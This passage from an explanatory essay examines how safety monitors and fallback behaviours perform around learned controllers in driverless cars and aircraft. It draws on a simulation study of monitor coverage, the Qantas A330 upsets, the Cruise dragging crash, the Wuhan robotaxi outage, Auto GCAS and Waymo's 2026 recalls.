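p × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.11p

The monitor then prevents about 89% of the accidents, rather than the 99% given by the original bound. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 10% of failures that the proof doesn't cover. The 10% figure depends on which mistakes the controller makes, so retraining the controller can change it.

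### Training that weakens the monitor

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a neural network to drive a car in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. The network turned sensor data directly into driving commands and learned by trial and error.

The monitor was a conventional program that used a simulated laser scanner. It compared two successive scans to track the objects ahead and estimate their relative speed. It applied the brakes if an object came within the car's braking distance. The monitor stayed the same throughout the experiment.

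The researchers tested each controller in 2,400 scenarios: four random variations of each combination of 150 routes and four traffic levels. The default level had 15 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed every trip with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. At its top speed of 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 28 metres in that time, enough to stop for a stationary obstacle on a dry road. This procedure tested the monitor on exactly the crashes that the controller would have caused. If the monitor could have braked earlier, a false alarm might have slowed the car enough to avoid the danger.

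The table gives the results for the default traffic and for twice as many vehicles.

| Training stage | Crashes per km alone, default | Coverage, default | Crashes per km with monitor, default | Crashes per km alone, more vehicles | Coverage, more vehicles | Crashes per km with monitor, more vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
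| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

The monitor made every version of the car safer, but only by a factor of two to four. In default traffic, training from stage 2 to stage 5 cut the controller's own crash rate by 42%, but the monitor's coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57, so the crash rate with the monitor stayed roughly the same.

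In the setting with more vehicles, the stage 5 controller crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 controller when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. With the monitor, the stage 5 controller also crashed about 14% more often than the stage 2 controller in each of the two settings with extra pedestrians.

An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it would stay the same would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre at stage 5, averaged over the four settings. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low. For this reason, Terrosi and colleagues want developers to test the controller and monitor together after every change.

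Better driving can lead to more crashes. Suppose, for example, that the monitor prevents 90% of crashes into objects straight ahead but only 20% of crashes from the side.

| Controller | Crashes ahead | Crashes from the side | Total without monitor | Coverage | Total with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 76% | 24 |
| After training that removes crashes ahead | 20 | 20 | 40 | 55% | 18 |
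| After training that also adds crashes from the side | 20 | 30 | 50 | 48% | 26 |

Lower coverage is not harmful in itself. If the controller learns to avoid crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, coverage falls but the car becomes safer. The car becomes more dangerous only if training also produces new crashes that the monitor can't prevent. Terrosi and colleagues didn't report which kinds of crash their controllers caused, so it is unclear what the stage 5 controller was doing wrong.

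The evidence that coverage can fall is stronger than the evidence that the car can become less safe. Each controller had at most 600 crashes in each traffic setting, and the paper gives no margins of error. The fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57 is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 18% rise in crashes could be partly due to chance, although the stage 5 controller did worse than the stage 2 controller in all four settings when both had the monitor. All five controllers also came from a single training run.

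Even at its best, the simulated car would have crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor, far too often for use on the road. The monitor raised false alarms on between 0.4% and 1% of the simulation's time steps, which at ten steps a second is equivalent to one every 10 to 25 seconds. The replay method ignored these alarms, so in the replay the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them.

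Terrosi and colleagues say that their numbers don't apply to real cars, and that the experiment can't show whether such reversals are common or rare. They present the experiment as proof that the effect exists, which is enough to rule out a safety argument that depends on its absence. They suggest repeating the training many times with more capable controllers to find out how often the effect occurs. They also ask whether using the monitor's alerts to train the controller would reduce coverage further. That seems plausible, because the controller would learn to avoid the dangers that the monitor can detect, so most of the remaining crashes would be ones that the monitor can't detect.

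## How can a monitor cause harm itself?

Terrosi and colleagues could ignore false alarms in their simulation, but on a real road a false alarm makes the car brake. The braking can injure the passengers, or the driver behind may fail to stop in time. A correct alarm can also do harm if it triggers the wrong fallback for the situation.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks the road ten times a second, and each check has a one in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it intervenes needlessly 0.36 times an hour, or about once every three hours. If the controller makes a mistake that calls for an intervention once in 10,000 hours, the monitor raises 3,600 false alarms for each such mistake. Even if it catches every mistake, only about one alarm in 3,600 is worth acting on.

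Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. The monitor performs 360 million checks for every dangerous situation, so even if 99.999% of them are right, it raises about 3,600 false alarms for each real one. Stopping the car at every alarm makes sense only if a needed stop prevents more than 3,600 times as much harm as an unneeded one causes. Improving the controller but not the monitor makes the ratio worse. If dangerous situations occur only once in 100,000 hours, there are 36,000 false alarms for each real one.

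These figures assume that the checks are independent, which is unlikely when they are a tenth of a second apart. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one camera image will probably look like one in the next. If false alarms come in runs of 20 checks on average, the same error rate per check causes a twentieth as many separate false interventions, or 180 for each real one.

These runs also weaken the obvious remedy, which is to act only when several checks in a row agree. The table gives the number of false alarms per needed intervention.

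| Chance that a false alarm repeats at the next check | Acting on the first alarm | Acting after two in a row | Acting after ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 (independent checks) | 3,600 | 0.04 | Practically none |
| 50% | 1,800 | 900 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 180 | 171 | 113 |

A second check removes nearly all false alarms if the monitor's errors are independent. But if each false alarm has a 95% chance of repeating at the next check, waiting for ten alarms in a row removes little more than a third of them. That wait takes 0.9 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 18 metres.

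Designers can also raise the threshold, so the monitor needs stronger evidence of an obstacle before it acts. This can remove even long runs of false alarms, but the monitor will miss some real obstacles that its sensors detect only faintly. Designers accept these drawbacks because a monitor that brakes every three hours is unusable. Uber accepted a similar drawback when it built the one-second braking delay into the car that crashed in Tempe.

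### Two dives near Learmonth

A delay can also fail to filter out errors that repeat at certain intervals. This happened on 7 October 2008 to a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The A330's flight control computers can push the nose down without the pilots' consent to protect against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. They do this if they calculate that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, is too high.

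ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official accident report, explains how the computers screened angle-of-attack data. Three units each supplied a value, and the computers normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed significantly from the other values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for isolated errors but could fail if a unit sent several false values 1.2 seconds apart, because a new one would arrive just as the stored value expired.

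As the aircraft cruised at 37,000 feet in clear weather, one unit began sending brief false values, repeatedly giving the angle of attack as 50.6 degrees when it was about 2. Over the next two minutes, the crew heard at least ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings, although a stall warning usually means the aircraft is flying too slowly. Maintenance data later showed that the flight control computers had detected a problem with the unit's data at about the time the trouble began, but they kept using its angle of attack.

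The computers then commanded a dive. It lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but the control surfaces on the tail took a second or two to respond. A second, milder dive came less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

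The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on this type of aircraft and the closely related A340. The fault was rare enough to satisfy the certification rules, which allow more frequent failures when the likely result is injuries rather than the loss of the aircraft. A monitor can therefore meet a very strict limit on false interventions and still injure more than a hundred people in one flight.

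Airbus redesigned how the computers handle angle-of-attack data, and the unit's manufacturer set out to improve its self-tests. The investigators also pointed to seat belts as a much simpler protection. At least 60 passengers had been sitting without theirs fastened, and they and the people who were standing suffered more and worse injuries than those who were belted in.

### Unneeded braking on the road

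Needless braking in cars is far more common than needless dives in aircraft. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating 695,000 Teslas after drivers reported sudden braking on clear roads. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla received more than 25,000. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case in June 2026, describes a typical incident as a loss of 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of the data also matched Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

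NHTSA identified no collisions, which the limited loss of speed helps to explain. If the driver behind brakes in the same way but 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the speed the front car has lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds. A loss of 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second) shortens the gap by 10 metres, which most drivers have to spare. A complete stop from 30 metres per second would shorten it by 45 metres. The Tesla drivers also usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which a passenger in a driverless taxi cannot do.

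The braking came from the cruise control and driving software, and NHTSA distinguishes it from Tesla's automatic emergency braking, which sounds a warning when it acts. The case is therefore better evidence of the effects of unneeded braking than of how often a separate monitor causes it. Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and incident reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA said that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety defect.

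Harder braking hurts people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation based on workplace injury records from the US government. Test drivers at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, suffered dozens of injuries in a year, including sprains and whiplash. Sudden braking was the most common cause, and the cars were often reacting to debris that wasn't there. Zoox contractors said that the software sometimes shut down, which also stopped the car abruptly. The records are incomplete and don't include hours driven, so they don't give an injury rate.

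Braking can also endanger the people in the car behind. Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors owned, recalled its software in 2024 because the cars could brake unexpectedly when another vehicle followed closely. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* says this may increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

In Cruise's most serious accident, a fallback meant to make a crash scene safer caused further harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the fallback made the car move again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

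*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Instead it sped up slightly, and braked hard only after hitting her.

The car's collision detector triggered the fallback. It was designed to keep the car still after some collisions and pull it out of traffic after others, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the detector misclassified this crash as a side collision. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car. It was also unnecessary, because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports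 that the software did not recognise this because of an error in the car's estimate of its location.

A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a watchdog timer would have had nothing to detect.

A much cruder check, software that compared the car's motion with its commands, ended the dragging. It stopped the car after the woman's body held the car back and made a front wheel spin. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Even so, five seconds passed between the wheelspin and the final stop.

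Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without their approval. He also criticises the term "minimal risk condition" because it means only that the car has come to a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option.

Cruise recalled all 950 copies of the software and said that its update would have kept the car still in this accident. It estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 271 million miles, as Waymo's had by June 2026, would have about three to 27 such collisions. According to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, regulators revoked Cruise's permit after the accident, and the company eventually ceased operations.

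### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

A driverless car can block a road by stopping and staying where it is, even though this might seem safer after the Cruise accident. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the taxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped and stayed in place in the Chinese city of Wuhan. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected.

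Police said only that they suspected a system failure. According to a Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with the company's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. If so, each car had a kind of dead man's switch on its connection to the servers, and a single fault triggered all of them.

The strategy depended on every place being safe enough to stop. Stopping may be safe on a quiet street, but The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out. Police said nobody was injured, although according to the Chinese commentary, several vehicles rear-ended stopped cars.

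The strategy also relied on people to rescue the cars and their passengers, and there weren't enough rescuers to help so many cars at once. One passenger tried for 30 minutes to reach customer service, which then told him to stay in the car, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place. A passenger in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), said he pressed the emergency button several times and the system hung up each time.

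Apollo Go suspended its service in the city the next day and reopened it in three districts about four months later. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China also stopped issuing new permits for cars that can drive without a person ready to take over, and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews. A mandatory national standard, whose draft was completed in June, requires the car to deal with the situation using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

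### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car sends a request to a remote helper to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. The cars could still reach their helpers during the outage, but too many of them sent requests at once.

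Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual number, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

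Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to collect it after the rest. The total includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights. It also leaves out shorter stops, which can still block a junction.

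The fallback depended on a helper answering promptly. Suppose a company has ten helpers who can each answer two requests a minute, and its cars normally send ten requests a minute in total. The helpers are busy half the time, and cars rarely wait long. If a blackout raises requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait five minutes.

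If the requests were independent and averaged ten a minute, a minute with 30 or more would occur about once in seven or eight years, so a planner who assumed independence would have had little reason to prepare for this. A blackout produces many such minutes in a row because it causes all the cars to send requests.

The queue then worsens the problem that caused it, because stationary cars slow traffic. Stanford CIS also describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A helper might need to move one car before another can go, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately. Stalled cars can also delay ambulances and fire engines. A Waymo representative told the commission that this had happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

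Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was much smaller. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which should help it react sooner. It can also mark an area as having a blackout so that cars there ask less often, which shortens the queue but removes some of the human checks. The loss of protection depends on how often a helper's answer differs from what the car would have done on its own. Waymo says it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop.

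### Choosing a response that does less harm

A monitor can respond mildly to an alarm at first and more strongly if the alarm persists, rather than either ignoring it or stopping the car. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and its monitor waits 0.9 seconds for ten alarms in a row before braking fully. If the car holds its speed during the wait, it stops about 51 metres after the first alarm. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared during the wait, it stops after about 45. If the alarm turns out to be false, the car has slowed by only 1.8 metres per second, and the gap to a driver behind who reacts 1.5 seconds later has shrunk by less than 3 metres.

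Gentle braking can't fully replace an immediate emergency stop, which would take about 33 metres. It is most useful where the monitor can detect a possible danger early and has time to check it. Designers can also set a lower threshold for a response that does little harm when it is wrong, so the monitor can act on weaker evidence.

The fallback should also depend on what has failed, because most failures leave part of the car working. The Wuhan cars had lost their connection, but the reports don't mention any fault in their cameras or brakes. The table suggests fallbacks for several failures.

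| What has gone wrong | What usually still works | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The car loses its connection to the company | Sensors, driving software and brakes | Drive on to a safe place and park |
| Traffic lights are dark across a district | Everything on the car | Treat junctions as four-way stops, and park if the streets become blocked |
| The car may have hit someone | Driving software and brakes, but the sensors may not see under the car | Stay still until a person has checked |
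| The driving software fails | Brakes, and perhaps a simple backup controller | Follow a stored path to the roadside, or brake in the lane if there isn't one |

The car has to identify the failure correctly to choose the right fallback, and Cruise's car did not. When the cause is uncertain, the car can compare the worst outcome of each option. After a collision on a city street, staying still might block traffic for several minutes, whereas moving might kill someone under the car. If the car loses its connection on a fast road, stopping in the lane is usually the more dangerous choice.

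Any fallback that waits for a person needs a time limit and a second plan. For example, a Waymo car that got no answer within 30 seconds could turn right at the junction if the way was clear and park in the next street. The limit would have to be much longer after a possible collision, when moving is more dangerous than waiting.

Companies can prepare for a surge by estimating how many cars one event could stop, instead of how many need help on an average day. They can then keep helpers in reserve, help cars blocking junctions first, and stop accepting new passengers before the queue gets long. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want companies to meet additional permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size.

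Extra helpers are useful only if the cars can contact them. Koopman's main concern is an earthquake, which could damage roads and cut power and mobile networks at the same time. Hundreds of cars might then need help but be unable to ask for it, and each would have to use only its own sensors and software to find a safe place to stop.

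## What have monitors achieved in aircraft and driverless cars?

The monitor with the clearest record of success is the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on American fighter jets. When a pilot is about to fly into the ground, it takes over, pulls the aircraft up and then hands back the controls. Its developers built it to protect human pilots, but its calculations don't depend on whether a person or a machine is flying.

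Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they faint in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up in cloud or darkness. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System* reports a US Air Force estimate that such crashes caused 75% of F-16 deaths and 26% of F-16 losses. The Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) across its F-16 fleet in 2013. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training flight and survived because the system rolled the aircraft upright.

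### Waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS uses a digital map of terrain heights and the aircraft's position. It repeats four steps throughout the flight:

1. It looks up the height of the ground around and ahead of the aircraft.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now.
3. It compares that path with the ground, plus a safety margin.
4. If the path stays clear, it does nothing. If the path is about to touch the margin, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

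This is the Simplex rule with a single escape manoeuvre as the backup. The height that the manoeuvre needs is roughly

Vt sin γ + V²(1 − cos γ)/a

where V is the speed, γ the angle of the dive, t the time it takes to roll upright and a the acceleration of the pull-up. The first part is the height lost during the roll, and the second is the height lost while the aircraft curves back to level flight.

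For example, an aircraft diving at 250 metres per second might need 1.5 seconds to roll upright before pulling up at 39 metres per second squared, about 4 g. It would lose about 400 metres before levelling out from a 30-degree dive and about 1,120 metres from a 60-degree dive, so the monitor would have to act much higher up in the steeper dive.

A monitor that acted two seconds earlier would take over 250 metres higher in the shallower dive. But fighter pilots deliberately dive at targets and fly low, so an early monitor would interrupt many manoeuvres that they had under control, and they would probably switch it off. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions. By the time the system acts, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. According to Defence Blog, the pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override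 the system.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, announced in May 2020 that Auto GCAS had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s (one aircraft presumably had two people on board). Defence Blog reports that more than 600 US Air Force F-16s carry the system. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* later credited it with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including an F-22 whose pilot had become disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Neither count of saved aircraft is a current official total. The system remains in use, and U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on its components in March 2026.

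These saves are better evidence than most claims of prevented accidents, because the system waits so long to intervene that an aircraft it rescues was almost certainly seconds from crashing. But coverage also depends on how many aircraft hit the ground with the system switched on. If there had been three such crashes alongside the 15 saves, coverage would be 83%.

Coverage also depends on whether deaths or lost aircraft are counted. If the Air Force's estimates still held, a perfect Auto GCAS would prevent three-quarters of F-16 deaths but only about a quarter of F-16 losses. Engine failures destroy aircraft but kill fewer people, because the pilot can often eject.

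### One known hazard and one known escape

Avoiding the ground is a task well suited to a monitor because the ground doesn't move and can be mapped years before a flight. Auto GCAS needs only an accurate map and an accurate position, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image. Collins Aerospace's taxiing demonstration had the same advantage because its centreline was mapped.

The escape manoeuvre is also simple. The sky above a diving aircraft is usually empty, so the same manoeuvre works over a mountain, a desert or the sea, and engineers can test it thoroughly. A car has no direction that is almost always safe. If it brakes, the driver behind may hit it, and if it swerves, it may hit someone in the next lane.

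For a fighter pilot, a false alarm usually means only a few seconds of hard climbing. The pilot is trained for violent manoeuvres and is strapped in, unlike many of the passengers near Learmonth.

Because Auto GCAS has so little to do, engineers could plausibly claim a low value for q, the term in Littlewood and Rushby's bound for the probability that the monitor has a design fault. Most of the remaining danger comes from its inputs. A new radio mast may be missing from the map, or a damaged aircraft may be unable to pull up as hard as the calculation assumes.

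### Learned pilots inside enforced limits

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. In 2023 learned controllers flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, the American military research agency that ran the project, announced the flights in April 2024.

The learned controllers flew inside limits that they could not change. The aircraft's own computers compare quantities such as acceleration with these limits, and disconnect the experimental software if the aircraft exceeds one. Safety pilots on board then take over, and they can also disconnect the software. DARPA said that the pilots never had to disconnect it during the dogfights.

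This arrangement let engineers test a controller in fast manoeuvres close to another jet without fully verifying it first. They could also change it often. DARPA reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

The flights are weaker evidence of how well the limits protect the aircraft. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed a takeover, Kalra and Paddock's formula would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of similar flights need one. The frequent software changes weaken even that claim. A flight without a takeover also doesn't show whether the limits prevented a problem or the controller flew well without them. And the fallback was an attentive test pilot, which a driverless taxi doesn't have.

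### Waymo's validation layer

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a Waymo blog post from December 2025, describes an onboard monitor that the company calls a validation layer. This layer checks the path proposed for the car by a component called the World Decoder, which also predicts what other road users will do. The World Decoder uses the output of two networks. One combines data from cameras, laser scanners and radar into a description of the objects around the car. The other is slower and interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lanes are clear.

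Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a post from August 2026, adds that the layer is itself a "separate, AI-based safety system". Waymo says the layer checks every proposed path against fixed physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, it acts as a "hard backstop".

By this description, the layer is a second check on the content of the controller's commands, but it's unclear how independent that check is. The World Decoder produces both the proposed paths and signals for checking them. Waymo also says the model's list of objects helps with safety checks while the car is driving, so if an object is missing from that list, the validation layer may miss it too. The posts don't mention separate sensors or object detection for the layer, either of which would reduce that risk.

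Waymo's layer is also AI-based, and Littlewood and Rushby's bound does not apply to learned checks. The layer may well combine learned and fixed checks, using a network to assess risk and fixed rules to enforce the physical limits. The bound could then apply to the fixed rules, but only for the hazards they address and only if their inputs are correct.

Both posts are a company's account of its own product. Neither gives figures for how often the layer rejects a path or how often those rejections are wrong, and neither explains what the car does after a rejection. They also cite no outside test of the layer.

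Waymo uses another program, the Critic, to find bad driving in simulations and in records of real trips. The company says that without a good Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But according to the December post, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same large model. A gap in that model's training could therefore affect all three.

### Two driving systems in one Mercedes

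The chip maker Nvidia sells driving software that runs two systems side by side. Nvidia describes one as an end-to-end AI system, meaning a network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, and the other as a safety-certified system for perception and planning. The software debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA at what Nvidia calls Level 2++, where the car can steer itself through city traffic but the driver has to supervise it.

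The pairing resembles Simplex, with the learned system driving and the conventional one in reserve. But Nvidia's description omits the rule for choosing between them, and the protection depends on that rule. If the conventional system checks each command and takes over while the car can still stop, it serves as both monitor and fallback. If the car instead follows whichever system is more confident, it could follow a network that is confident but wrong. A safety certificate for the conventional system alone would not establish which rule the car uses.

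### The case for a single network

Other developers want to do without the separate parts. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end networks, which they say can reason like humans. Supporters argue that summarising the road as a list of objects discards information that could help a network drive, such as which way a cyclist is looking. Hand-written rules also work only in situations that somebody anticipated, whereas a network can improve with every new example. It may also adapt to a new city without a detailed map.

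Waymo accepts part of this argument. It has replaced many specialised networks with a few large ones, and says that data, rather than "brittle human priors", should determine what is relevant. But Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios reports no measurements to support this. It also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing, and that rapid progress in AI could still prove its rivals right.

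A car driven by an end-to-end network can still have a monitor. Terrosi and colleagues were able to combine the two in a simulated car because the monitor measured distances with its own laser scanner. A monitor that relies on the controller's list of objects would be harder to attach to an end-to-end network, but it would also be weaker.

### The hazards behind the 2026 recalls

When a driverless taxi company finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA and usually fixes the cars with new software. The number of vehicles in the report is the number with the faulty software, not the number that did something dangerous. The table lists four recalls from 2026.

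| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads (filed 6 May) | 3,791 | One car detected possible floodwater, slowed down and drove on | Kept cars away from fast roads likely to flood |
| Waymo, construction zones (decided 8 June) | 3,871 | Cars drove past closure signs and between cones | Restricted freeway driving until it had updated the software |
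| Zoox, heavy smoke (filed 16 July) | 105 | One car entered a fire scene hidden by smoke | Strengthened its measures for avoiding active fires |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (filed 19 November) | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes in 11 incidents | Stopped freeway rides, with a permanent fix still to come |

In the flood case, the sensors appear to have worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, describes an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to drive through, and slowed down but kept going. It had no rule strict enough to make it stop. The defect affected only faster roads, where stopping in a lane is dangerous, so slowing down may have been a compromise. But the filing leaves the space for the cause blank. It doesn't mention the validation layer either, so an outsider can't tell whether the layer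 had no rule about water or had one and classified the water as shallow enough.

Waymo responded the same day with weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. This protects passengers without relying on an onboard monitor, but only if the company anticipates the flood. By 22 May it had also paused its service in Atlanta after a car stopped in floodwater, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

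The construction-zone recall involved several different mistakes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reviewed six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

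A monitor that checked only for obstacles would have approved these paths. Cones stand far enough apart for a car to fit between them, so the monitor would need a rule that treats a row of cones as a wall. In Phoenix it would have needed to read the signs or have an up-to-date list of closures. If the software recognised the cones but ranked another hazard as more urgent, a monitor with the same ranking would repeat the mistake. Waymo's filing doesn't mention a monitor in any of these events.

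Waymo's update improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. Waymo also improved its information about planned works and gave remote staff more ways to help.

By October, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury. It blames unusual circumstances, so it is unclear whether the June update failed or the cars met a new problem.

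An incident on 6 November shows how hard it can be to write a rule in advance. California's highway patrol was running a traffic break, in which officers weave across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A distance monitor would have allowed the Waymo to pass, because it had room. A rule against overtaking any police car with its lights on would have prevented the attempt, but would also leave cars waiting behind police cars parked at the roadside.

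On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the country the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. The state will keep its ban until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

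Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, for intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says the recall followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of an officer it had been obeying. A monitor could guard against this by having the car obey the officer's last clear signal until the officer gave a new one. Uber's software in Tempe also discarded information it still needed.

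Driverless cars have broken some rules that are easy to write down. Drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that set off again too early. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. NHTSA has since opened a new inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars, and The Straits Times reports most of the violations happened after the update. Waymo says its validation layer checks compliance with traffic laws. The layer may have lacked a rule about buses, misread the lights or allowed an exception, but the public record doesn't show which.

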